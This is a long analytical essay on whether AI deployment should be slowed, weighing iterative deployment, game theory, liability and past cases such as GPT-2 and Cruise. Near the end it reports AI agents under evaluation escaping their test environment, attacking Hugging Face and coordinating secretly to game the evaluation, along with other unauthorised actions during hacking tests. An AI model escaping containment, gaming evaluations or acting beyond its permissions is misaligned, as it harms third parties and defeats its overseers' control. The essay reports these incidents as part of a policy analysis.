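AI companies have long argued that slowing deployment would also slow learning about its harms. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) says "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" because nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a system. Under its policy of iterative deployment, OpenAI releases a system, watches what happens, and uses the lessons to improve the next one. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* concludes that if AI improves gradually, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

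OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* also makes a political argument, that releasing AI gradually gives the public and policymakers time to experience the technology and write rules while the stakes are fairly low. This uses premise 4 to support the opposite conclusion. If lawmakers act only on what they have seen, keeping AI away from the public may leave them with nothing to act on. The EU's ban on "nudification" apps, for example, came soon after the Grok scandal.

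Much of this is right, and the flattering ChatGPT update shows that a developer's own tests can miss what users notice in days. But the argument supports gradual expansion better than it supports maximum speed. OpenAI's 2023 statement itself describes releasing systems to "a steadily broadening group of people". OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that limited internal use of a new model, before any member of the public had used it, revealed failures that the company's tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests and safeguards, and then restored limited access.

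A small release is often enough to reveal a harm. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 10,000. Among 30,000 users, there would be three cases on average and a 95% chance of at least one. Releasing it to 300 million people would raise that chance to practically 100%, but it would also lead to about 30,000 cases. The wider release would bring more benefits, but the company would learn almost nothing more about whether the harm exists.

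Some harms take time to appear, and adding users does not make them appear sooner. If pupils' reasoning declines only after a year with an AI tutor, a million pupils using it for a month will not reveal the decline, but a few thousand using it for a year may. Fast growth is dangerous in this case because many more people start using the system before the harm is discovered, just as they do while legislators draft a law.

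Gradual expansion can also produce better evidence than a sudden launch, because people who don't yet have access serve as a comparison group. If everyone gets the product on the same day, the company has to rely on anecdotes and lawsuits. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% rise in suicides, a company would need to compare about 18 million users with 18 million similar people without access over a year. It could do this by choosing at random which regions get the product first.

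OpenAI's critics also dispute where the burden of proof lies. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, thought the newer statement tipped the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, according to Fortune (2025). An adaptive speed limit would instead bar the company from expanding deployment until the evidence justifies it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, goes further. In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, it argues that if a system has a decent chance of causing human extinction, people should wait to build it, because nobody learns from a mistake of that kind. The argument is about development, but the same limit applies to learning by doing in general.

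### Where measured expansion fails

The case for starting small is weak when use is easy to reverse and the benefits are large. The reversible tutor was worth +10 if deployed immediately and +8.2 if piloted first. Similarly, a tool that suggests titles for office documents does not need a year-long pilot in one department before wider release.

Starting small also fails to reveal harms that are very rare or slight. Detecting a 1% rise in suicides by the method above would take more than 1.7 billion people in each group. Faster deployment would not reveal such a harm either, so decisions about it have to be based on how the system works and on individual cases.

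Other harms arise only when nearly everybody uses a system. One job applicant who has a model write a polished letter gains an advantage, but if every applicant does, employers can no longer tell them apart by their letters. A trial with a hundred applicants would not show this. An opinion piece in Business & Finance gives an older example, the refrigerant Freon. Testing it in a few kitchens would have revealed nothing about the ozone layer. Chemists could still predict the harm, and in 1974 they worked out that such gases could destroy ozone, eleven years before other scientists reported the hole over Antarctica.

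A pilot can mislead when its users differ from those who come later. Trusted professionals who volunteer to try a chatbot will not behave like lonely fifteen-year-olds. Attackers' behavior changes even more, because they target products that have enough users to be profitable. An email assistant with a thousand users may finish its trial without a serious prompt injection because no criminal had heard of it, and the attacks will start once it has ten million users.

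Limiting the number of users limits the damage only if damage grows with use. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested and had no public users. When a system can act on other people's computers, even a small trial needs strict limits on what the system can reach, or the damage may not be small.

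## Technologists' objections to slowing down

The economic models support a slower pace for some uses, on the assumption that somebody can set that pace. Many people who build, fund or advise on AI doubt that anyone can, or think that slowing down would do too much harm. They argue that delay causes deaths, that rivals would carry on regardless, that companies already have enough reason to be careful, and that governments or large firms would abuse any control over the pace.

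### Leaders who want to slow development

By September 2026, several heads of leading AI companies had called for slower AI development, and others had publicly refused. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) collects their statements, and *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* (The Next Web) compares the supervisors that three of them want.

| Leader | Slower development? | Who should check the companies |
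|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Yes | A federal agency that can block a release |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Yes | An international forum like the one for nuclear energy |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Yes | A standards body that the industry funds and the government oversees |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Yes | Competitors, with a week or two to test each new model |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Welcomes "deliberate pacing" | A broad group of countries and fields, including academia |
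| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Not a coordinated slowdown | Each company, under competition and liability |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | No | Each company, under market forces |

People within one company have also taken different positions. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing development, in case that becomes necessary. Fortune (2026) named Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, among the signatories. Seven weeks later, Meta's CEO, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected a coordinated slowdown. The two positions are compatible, since building the tools doesn't commit anyone to using them.

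In these statements, none of the leaders asks schools, hospitals or employers to adopt AI more slowly. Amodei even pointed to how much adoption is still to come, saying at a conference in September that companies were using maybe 5% or 10% of the technology's possible value, and that this would be true even if development froze, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*. Critics of deployment who cite Altman, Hassabis or Musk as allies are therefore citing statements that don't address the pace of deployment.

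### Does delay cost lives?

The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and called it a form of murder to let people die whom a blocked AI system would have saved. His examples of deaths AI could prevent include those from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. His firm has backed AI companies including OpenAI, so he also has a financial stake in the matter.

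The manifesto also makes a more careful economic argument, citing the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its value and everyone else gets the rest. If that holds for AI, a company that delays a product worth €100 million a year by a year loses €2 million while others lose €98 million, so it would be too willing to wait. The models of slower adoption assume instead that the company is too eager to deploy, because others bear the damage. Either can be true, depending on the product. The 2% is an average over past technologies, and Grok's image tools, for example, were probably not worth 49 times as much to the public as xAI earned from them.

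Fortune (2023) responded to the manifesto by asking whether anyone was seriously calling for AI to be slowed down in science and medicine. That response is weaker now, because Pope Leo's advice to adopt AI more slowly extends to hospitals. Anyone who gives such advice needs to know how much harm a delay would do, and there are good figures on this for two uses of AI.

In *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, estimated how many lives would be lost by keeping self-driving cars off the market until they were nearly perfect. The paper describes two of the 500 futures they examined. In one, Americans can buy self-driving cars from 2020, when the cars are only 10% safer than the average driver. The cars improve until they are about 90% safer in 2035, and they cover 80% of all miles by 2060. By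 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the other, regulators insist on near-perfection and sales begin in 2040. People then switch faster, so the cars cover 80% of miles by 2070, but by then they have saved only 580,000 lives, 520,000 fewer than in the first future.

The early start saved more lives in the long run in all 500 futures. It also saved more in the short run in nearly all of them, even compared with a milder rule requiring cars to be 75% safer, according to passages of the full study quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

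These results assume that the first cars are safer, and Kalra and Groves acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If self-driving cars had done a tenth of the driving, about 370 fewer people would have died if the cars were 10% safer, and about 370 more if they were 10% more dangerous. Kalra also feared that one bad crash could set off a backlash that stopped the industry, and thought the right policy was "probably somewhere in between" the two extremes. RAND disclosed that her spouse ran a company developing self-driving vehicles, which makes her caution more persuasive.

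Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, took something like that middle course. It went from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo calculates that human drivers in the same areas would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or a death over that distance. Its cars had about three, or 95% fewer. They also had 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

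Waymo publishes these figures itself, but federal rules require it to report the crashes, and it lists the reports so that outsiders can repeat the analysis. The comparison for all injuries includes an estimate of human drivers' crashes that were not reported to the police. Without that estimate, Waymo's advantage would still be about 74%. The figures don't yet show how many lives the cars save. US roads see a little over one death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered, too few for a reliable comparison.

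On the city streets where they drive, Waymo's cars are already roughly as safe as the ones RAND imagined for 2035, and the company achieved this without selling mediocre cars to the whole country. The choice between early cars and excellent ones was less stark than RAND's two futures suggest. But the same record means that further delay would allow serious crashes that the cars could prevent. Waymo estimates that its cars, driving 4 million miles a week, prevent one serious-injury crash every eight days, or about 46 a year. A city that spends a year deciding whether to admit them is accepting its share of those crashes. This argument applies only to self-driving cars with a record like Waymo's, since others have been less safe, including the Uber test car that killed someone in 2018.

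The evidence from breast cancer screening has a stronger design because women were randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years.

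| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000 women) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000 women) |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 12% drop in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the data are consistent with anything from a 35% drop to an 18% rise. Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to show that AI was no more than 20% worse, and it did. They stated that the study "was not powered to show superiority" on this outcome (quoted in Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). The news site ecancer overstated the result by reporting as a finding that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%.

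The rise in detection is harder to attribute to chance. Going by the percentages, screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. That is 76 more, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra tumours would presumably have been found at a later screening, or never, because some grow too slowly to cause harm. In a country that screens a million women a year, waiting another year to introduce AI would mean finding about 1,400 fewer cancers at screening. Nobody knows how many deaths that represents, because the trial did not measure deaths. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists' reading work also fell by 44%, which is valuable where radiologists are scarce.

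Andreessen's objection is right about uses like these, but his claim about "any deceleration" is much broader. Both benefits came from careful deployment. Waymo added cities and rides in steps, and the Swedish researchers compared their method with ordinary screening in a randomised trial. The final results appeared almost five years after the first woman enrolled, and by then many Swedish regions had already begun to use the method. Responsibility was also fairly clear in both cases. Waymo operates the cars and must report their crashes, and at least one radiologist still reads every mammogram. Neither case is evidence about a chatbot for teenagers or a program that scores loans, for which nobody has comparable measurements.

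They also don't measure the benefits lost if development slows. Altman has argued that companies should build more data centres because, with too little computing power, the world would have to choose between curing cancer and improving education (quoted in Clarence-Smith, *The first American pope has emerged*). No one can check this claim the way they can check a crash rate, because the cure doesn't exist yet. Delaying the adoption of a proven tool, however, deprives people of a benefit they could have now. So for uses like screening, the objection is stronger against slower adoption than against the slower development Amodei wants.

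Part of the objection applies even to a careful, step-by-step rollout. A woman whose tumour a radiologist missed will seldom learn that software would have found it, so she won't sue the hospital for adopting it late. A woman harmed by the software can complain, and a journalist may write about her. Hospital boards and regulators therefore hear much more about patients harmed by hasty adoption than about those harmed by delay, and they may be too slow even when they mean well. Critics of fast deployment rarely discuss this bias. The best remedy is probably to publish an estimate of the harm from waiting with every decision to wait, though such estimates will be poor for new uses.

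### The race as a game

A company may agree that a slower pace would be better for everyone and still refuse to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the leading developers as being in this position.

Suppose companies A and B share a market worth 10. If they deploy at the same speed, each gets 5. If only one deploys fast, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Each company that deploys fast also causes accidents and scandals that damage trust in AI, which costs A and B 2 each. The first number in each cell is A's result, and the second is B's.

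| | B goes slow | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slow | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| A goes fast | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by going fast whether B goes slow (6 instead of 5) or fast (1 instead of 0). B reasons the same way, so both go fast and get 1, although each would have got 5 if both went slow. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A rule can change the outcome if it binds both companies. A fine of 2 for going fast would reduce the 6 to 4 and the 1 to −1, and both would choose to go slow. Liability can do the same. If each fast company had to bear all 4 of the damage it causes, a company going fast alone would get 8 − 4 = 4, which is less than the 5 it would get by going slow. Against a fast rival, it would get 2 by going slow and only 1 by going fast. So the race argument is a reason not to rely on companies to slow down voluntarily, but it doesn't show that a slowdown is impossible.

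The right remedy also depends on whether the companies really are in a prisoner's dilemma. John Strand, who owns a security firm, told TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will do it too. In the table, that belief wouldn't help, because a company gains by racing even when it is certain its rival will go slow. Strand's remark fits a game in which racing alone is worse than slowing down together, perhaps because the lone racer gets all the blame. If the 6 in the table were a 4, each company would go slow as long as it trusted the other. Outside evaluators who can confirm what each company is doing, as Amodei proposes, might then be enough, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma someone also has to punish the company that cheats.

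The race argument is strongest between countries, because no authority can fine both the United States and China. President Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that he wanted to keep America's lead. He called the safety warnings a "hoax", according to *AI's slowdown fight isn't just tech's problem, it's every employer's* (Dunham, 2026). Beijing described the executives' proposals as fearmongering from a Cold War playbook. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "confrontation and malicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI.

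These reactions make an early agreement unlikely, but Guo objected at least partly to how the proposal treated China. In his essay, Amodei had called a Chinese lead a grave danger to the world, and few governments would welcome an invitation to cooperate on those terms. Guo neither offered a slowdown nor ruled one out. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that both governments were considering blocking access to their best AI, so security fears may lead each of them to restrict release without an agreement. David Sacks, an investor who was the White House's AI adviser until March, had warned in June that such restrictions would undercut the American effort to stay ahead (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026)). But Altman, who leads one of the competing companies, has written that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

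The argument about competition with China often does not apply outside frontier research. A welfare agency that introduces a model for benefit claims office by office is not competing with a Chinese rival, and neither are most schools, courts and public hospitals. They may forgo large benefits by delaying, but they do not also risk losing ground to a competitor.

Companies that sell chatbots to the public do compete, but usually under a law that can bind them all. A country that restricts a feature for children can apply the restriction to foreign products as well as its own. Supporters of the race argument can answer that money from consumers pays for frontier research, so slower sales would weaken a country's developers. This is a fair objection to a general slowdown, but a much weaker one to a limit on one risky feature, which would take only a small part of a large company's revenue.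 Legal limits are harder to enforce when a model's weights are public, because people can run the model on their own computers.

Anna Tavis, a professor of human capital management at New York University, told Dunham that employers also face a prisoner's dilemma, and that for one company to freeze AI deployment on its own is "basically surrender". A retailer that keeps its staff while competitors automate may be unable to match their prices. Tavis concludes that only government can slow all employers at once. Without government action, she wants each company to decide who vets its AI suppliers, and she rejects blaming the supplier when something goes wrong. A company can do this without falling behind, because vetting a supplier costs far less than giving up the product.

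### Do companies already have reason to be careful?

Zuckerberg thinks a coordinated slowdown is unnecessary because customers already give companies a reason to build safely. "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them," he wrote on 15 September 2026, meaning agents that don't do what their users ask. He added that Meta had delayed its own agent, Muse, over safety and security concerns without first asking competitors to do the same. He also thinks companies face "significant liability" if their products cause harm. CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely* (2026) noted that his position set him apart from the leaders of other top companies.

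Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips on which most large models run, said the same day that a company should pause if it notices a product is unsafe, and that companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can". He called the choice between speed and safety a false one and saw no need for new laws. This view has a respectable basis, since a company knows its product better than a regulator does and can withdraw a bad version in an afternoon. OpenAI's quick reversal of the flattering ChatGPT update is a good example of the market working, and Muse may be another.

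Altman disagrees with Huang about how much safety conflicts with progress. He wrote that development should be slower than it could be because safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and monitoring "have significant costs". Huang is right that the conflict sometimes disappears, as when a more accurate emergency brake makes a self-driving car both safer and smoother. But testing still takes time. Huang's advice to pause also works only if the company notices the danger, and OpenAI had no launch test for flattery when it released the update.

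The larger weakness is that Zuckerberg's phrase "misaligned with them" covers only harm to an agent's users. Customers punish an agent that fails them, but they have no reason to punish one that harms outsiders, such as the women in Grok's images, a person whose data it leaks, or a company whose systems it breaks into. Market discipline also works badly when harm is rare or slow to appear, even if it falls on the buyer.

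Liability is supposed to cover those cases, and Sacks relies on it heavily. He told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were free to slow down but should stop asking for an approval process that would replace product liability (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). He also told CBS that the alarm about AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

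Whether liability makes companies careful depends on how often they pay. Suppose a product causes €1 million of harm a year to outsiders, and a safeguard costing €200,000 would prevent all of it, so society should want the safeguard. But if victims recover only 5% of their losses, because most never learn the cause or can't afford a lawyer, the company expects to pay €50,000 and saves money by leaving the safeguard out. Courts would have to award more than four times the harm in successful cases before adding the safeguard would save the company money.

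The threat of a lawsuit does too little to deter very large harms, because a company worth €100 billion that causes €1 trillion of damage can pay at most a tenth of it. Insurance could help if the law required it, although insurers would struggle to price a disaster that has never happened.

Constantin points out that Europe has already chosen liability with its new Product Liability Directive. Anyone who proposes liability instead of regulation should welcome such laws and support extending them to purely financial losses. Under effective liability, companies would expect to pay for all the damage they caused, so they would launch risky products more slowly and harmless ones as fast as before. On this point, Sacks and the critics of fast deployment are closer than they sound, and disagree mainly about whether the courts can hold companies liable in time.

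Some insiders doubt that incentives are enough. Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah said at the presentation of the encyclical that AI companies' incentives "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing", according to Wagman (2026). No one has measured how careful the market makes companies, so neither side can quantify its claim. Meta's delay of Muse shows that a company will sometimes wait, but it doesn't show how often companies wait when a competitor is about to launch.

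### Who would control the pace?

Sacks raised another objection in a May post responding to the Pope. He asked how people could stop a government with sweeping power over AI development from using it to censor, watch and control them, and called this "the real alignment problem" (quoted in MRC Free Speech America, 2026). Alignment normally means making an AI system do what people want, and Sacks was suggesting that this is harder to do with governments than with AI.

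Dean Ball, the organising author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and now a critic of the administration, was disappointed by the encyclical for a different reason. He thought it put the Church in the awkward role of a "European technocratic regulatory advocate", when people need guidance on what is uniquely human once machines can think (quoted at length in *‘The Grand Humbling’*, from the pro-Pope newsletter *Letters from Leo*). His complaint is about the Church's priorities and doesn't show that regulation would fail. *Letters from Leo* replies that most of the encyclical is about Ball's questions. It also dismisses Sacks's warning as convenient for someone who invests in the companies concerned. His investments are a reason to examine the warning closely, but they don't refute it, and governments have often kept emergency powers long after the emergency.

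More direct evidence supports the fear of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant for it. A later *Behind the Curtain* column by Axios (2026) noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts for a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers do not. If certification costs €5 million, a company with €10 billion in revenue would pay 0.05% of it, while a start-up with €2 million in revenue could not afford it. Critics therefore suspect that large companies ask for rules to keep competitors out. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* fairly calls this a charge, not a proven motive. But a rule can protect large companies even if they proposed it in good faith.

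Limits on the pace of deployment could protect large companies from new competitors. Suppose a regulator lets every chatbot company increase its users by 10% a year. A company with a billion users may add 100 million, and a newcomer with 10,000 may add 1,000. The newcomer will never catch up, however good its product is. A regulator could avoid this by exempting companies until they reach about a million users. However, small companies made many of the apps that produce fake nude pictures, so the exemption would have to exclude uses that are dangerous at any size.

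Sacks made a similar complaint about the developers' own plans, accusing companies that seek relief from competition law so they can agree on a pace of wanting to "form a cartel". He also questioned the independence of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Nadella supports pacing and embedded evaluators but shares part of this worry, writing that the effort "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities". Musk's plan to have competitors test each other's models has a similar difficulty, because competitors have reason to exaggerate faults as well as find real ones.

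The Substack writer Magatte objects, on behalf of poor countries, to requiring permission before AI is deployed. An entrepreneur in Dakar has no lobbyist in Brussels or Washington, and corrupt officials can demand bribes for licences. Low-income countries account for less than 1% of ChatGPT use, so Magatte argues that people there need access more urgently than protection. Magatte still wants companies to be legally responsible for serious harm, and wants people to get an explanation and a way to appeal when an automated system refuses them credit, work or a public service. Critics of fast deployment want much the same things.

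The main reply to all these objections is that fast deployment without rules also concentrates power. According to Tech Brew's *Thou shalt not scale*, Leo's complaint is that too few people develop and govern AI. On the day the encyclical appeared, Altman described a future in which people buy intelligence "from us on a meter", like water or electricity. Governments regulate the price and supply of water partly because customers can't easily do without it. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) rejects both Trump's view that no regulation is necessary and the idea of leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Amodei has said that leaders of AI companies, including him, should not be the ones to decide the technology's future.

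Huang's answer to concentrated power is open models. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that in July he persuaded Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter supporting them. Models that anyone can download spread power, and they would help the entrepreneur in Dakar. But they also make a pace limit much harder to enforce, so people who want both dispersed power and a controlled pace have to give up some of one to get the other.

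Sacks's fear also applies to some kinds of slowdown more than others. A national agency that can forbid any model would hold a great deal of power, which someone could misuse, but a hospital that decides to try a system on one ward first gains no power over anyone else. When the state itself delays using AI, the delay limits government power. For example, barring the police from using face recognition until a court has settled who is responsible for mistakes would protect citizens from the surveillance Sacks describes.

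Some versions of slower deployment would still increase surveillance. A regulator that caps the number of users, or bars children from a chatbot, needs companies to count users and check their ages. Harris and Raskin suggest that companies should know who they give a model to, which would create records of who uses AI. A government could later demand those records for other purposes. Legislators can reduce the danger by requiring companies to delete identity data after a check and requiring a court order for access, but a future legislature could repeal both protections.

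## What happened when deployment was slowed

Companies and regulators have held back particular AI systems in five well-known cases. OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019. In 2023, Italy suspended ChatGPT and California suspended Cruise's driverless taxis. Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The shortest of these delays lasted four weeks, and Cruise's driverless taxis never returned.

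### GPT-2 in four sizes

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest version, which had 124 million weights. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email or fill social media with abuse. It published a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), the company wanted time to test for bias and prepare for misuse, and for society to get used to such models.

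OpenAI and its outside partners used the nine months to study the model. Researchers at Cornell University, for example, asked people how credible they found its texts. The August version scored 6.72 out of 10 and the full model 6.91, so publishing the full model would add little danger from credible generated text. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own report, gives "minimal evidence of misuse" as one reason for publishing the larger versions.

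In August, two recent Brown University graduates bypassed the last stage of the release by publishing their own model of the same size, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Stability AI's staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 failed sooner. The company offered the model through a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

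The delay inconvenienced few people, because few needed GPT-2 for anything. What it achieved is unclear, because the model was weak by later standards and releasing it all at once would probably have done little harm. OpenAI also could not undo any stage of the release once it had published the weights.

### A month without ChatGPT in Italy

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. The authority objected that the company had no legal basis for training on personal data, that the chatbot made false statements about people, and that nothing kept young children from using it. The authority published a list of required changes in April, and ChatGPT became available in Italy again on the 28th.

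Within four weeks, OpenAI explained on its website how it used personal data and gave Europeans a form to opt out of having their data used for training. It also asked Italian users to confirm that they were adults, or over 13 with a parent's consent, though a child could get past this by lying. OpenAI did not fix the model's false statements about people in that time. It said it had no technical means of correcting them and offered to delete the data instead.

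Economists used the ban to estimate the effect of losing ChatGPT by comparing programmers in Italy with those in other European countries, but their results disagree. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), which followed more than 8,000 programmers, found that Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. A later version with more than 36,000 programmers, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones got less done on routine tasks. *Beyond Code* (2025) put the immediate drop in output at 8.7%. If that had lasted all four weeks of the ban, each programmer would have lost a little under two days' work.

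All three estimates are probably too low for people who really lost access, because the ban was easy to evade. Searches for "VPN", a tool that can make a user appear to be in another country, rose in Italy during the ban and fell afterwards. If a quarter of the programmers who relied on ChatGPT evaded the ban, an average loss of 8.7% across the whole group would mean a loss of 11.6% for the rest. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, stayed available throughout.

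### The suspension of Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her too. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, calling the cars unsafe and accusing the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise then stopped its driverless service nationwide.

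Engineers addressed the technical fault within weeks. The car had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so its software made it pull over. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change that behaviour. Its management problems were harder to fix. A law firm hired by Cruise found poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, whom the company had not plainly told about the dragging. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise dismissed about a quarter of its staff. Its cars returned to a few cities in 2024 with human drivers, but General Motors stopped funding the taxis that December, after spending more than $10 billion.

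California suspended only Cruise. Waymo kept its permits and built a safety record that is now a reason not to delay its cars further. A ban on all driverless cars would have stopped the careful company along with the careless one. Cruise also could not practically evade the order, because anyone can see a taxi with nobody at the wheel. Regulators would find it much harder to stop people using a chatbot.

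### A head start for defenders

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. It gave the model to companies including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco so they could look for weaknesses in their own products, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Willison's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

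The website mythos.one lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, more than 40 further organisations and $100 million in usage credits. The public waited nine weeks. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which routes risky requests to a different model, and Mythos 5, which removes some of those safeguards for trusted partners. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, the company kept this division in the next version, so the initial delay has become a lasting limit on who may use the model and for what.

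Finding a flaw protects nobody until the software's maker fixes it and users install the fix, so the number of flaws found is a poor measure of how well the partners used their nine weeks. Anthropic chose the partners, and a small firm whose software runs a water plant may need the help more than Microsoft does. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* had proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access. Such a board would also let testers criticise a model without fearing that its developer would exclude them next time.

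### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, explained in general terms why such a head start matters. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability the "adaptation buffer". At first only a few rich companies can build a model with a new ability, but better chips and methods then make it cheaper to match. If the first such model costs $1 billion to train and the price falls by two-thirds each year, matching it costs about $37 million after three years and about $4 million after five.

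To keep the ability from spreading, a government would have to monitor more and more computers as the price fell. Toner thinks this is unrealistic and would lead to authoritarian controls. She would rather use the buffer to prepare for when anyone can have the ability. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) makes a similar case and divides the preparation into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and repairing the damage. For hacking, that could mean limiting who can use the strongest tools, fixing software, and keeping backups that let a hospital recover within a day.

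The length of the buffer depends largely on how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones. In late 2025 the research group Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months, and the UK AI Security Institute put it at four to eight. By these estimates, the buffer for Mythos Preview's abilities, counted from April, would end between July and early December 2026. But both estimates are of general ability, and an open model may match a closed one on exam questions well before it can break into a network, so the buffer for hacking could be longer. It could also be shorter, because developers can train a cheap model on an expensive one's answers.

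Even an eight-month buffer is short for some defenders. If hospitals update their scanners once a year, at times spread evenly over the year, about a third of the scanners will still lack the fix when the buffer ends and will be exposed to anyone with a good enough model.

Restricting a release does not necessarily lengthen the buffer, because competitors keep working. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September, reached the company's highest danger level for hacking about five months after Mythos Preview appeared. The restriction does change who gets the ability first. This is valuable when defenders have something to fix, but much less so for a harm such as the wrongful refusal of a loan, where nobody is preparing a defence.

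The buffer also begins when a model first gains the ability, which may be months before anyone outside the company hears about it. Keeping the ability secret therefore leaves defenders less time to prepare.

### Harm before release

In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating agents for hacking skills when they left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. About 700 of them attacked the platform over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), which drew on an investigation by METR. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, trying to work out how to pass the evaluation. Three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating for METR (2026).

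Slowing public release could not have prevented this attack. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove it was an internal prototype that the company never meant to release.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that later tests suggest the safeguards on the company's public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. If so, the agents inside the company were less well guarded than a customer's would have been. A developer that postpones a release by six months but keeps testing and using the model has more time to find faults, but also runs the internal risks for longer. Whether the delay makes people safer depends on how the developer guards the model in the meantime.

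Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Meta had seen escapes like OpenAI's during internal tests. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models while testing their hacking skills. Most came from Mythos 5, the version Anthropic reserves for trusted partners. Better containment will help, but researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say it will not be enough on its own as agents become more capable.

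### OpenAI holds back two models

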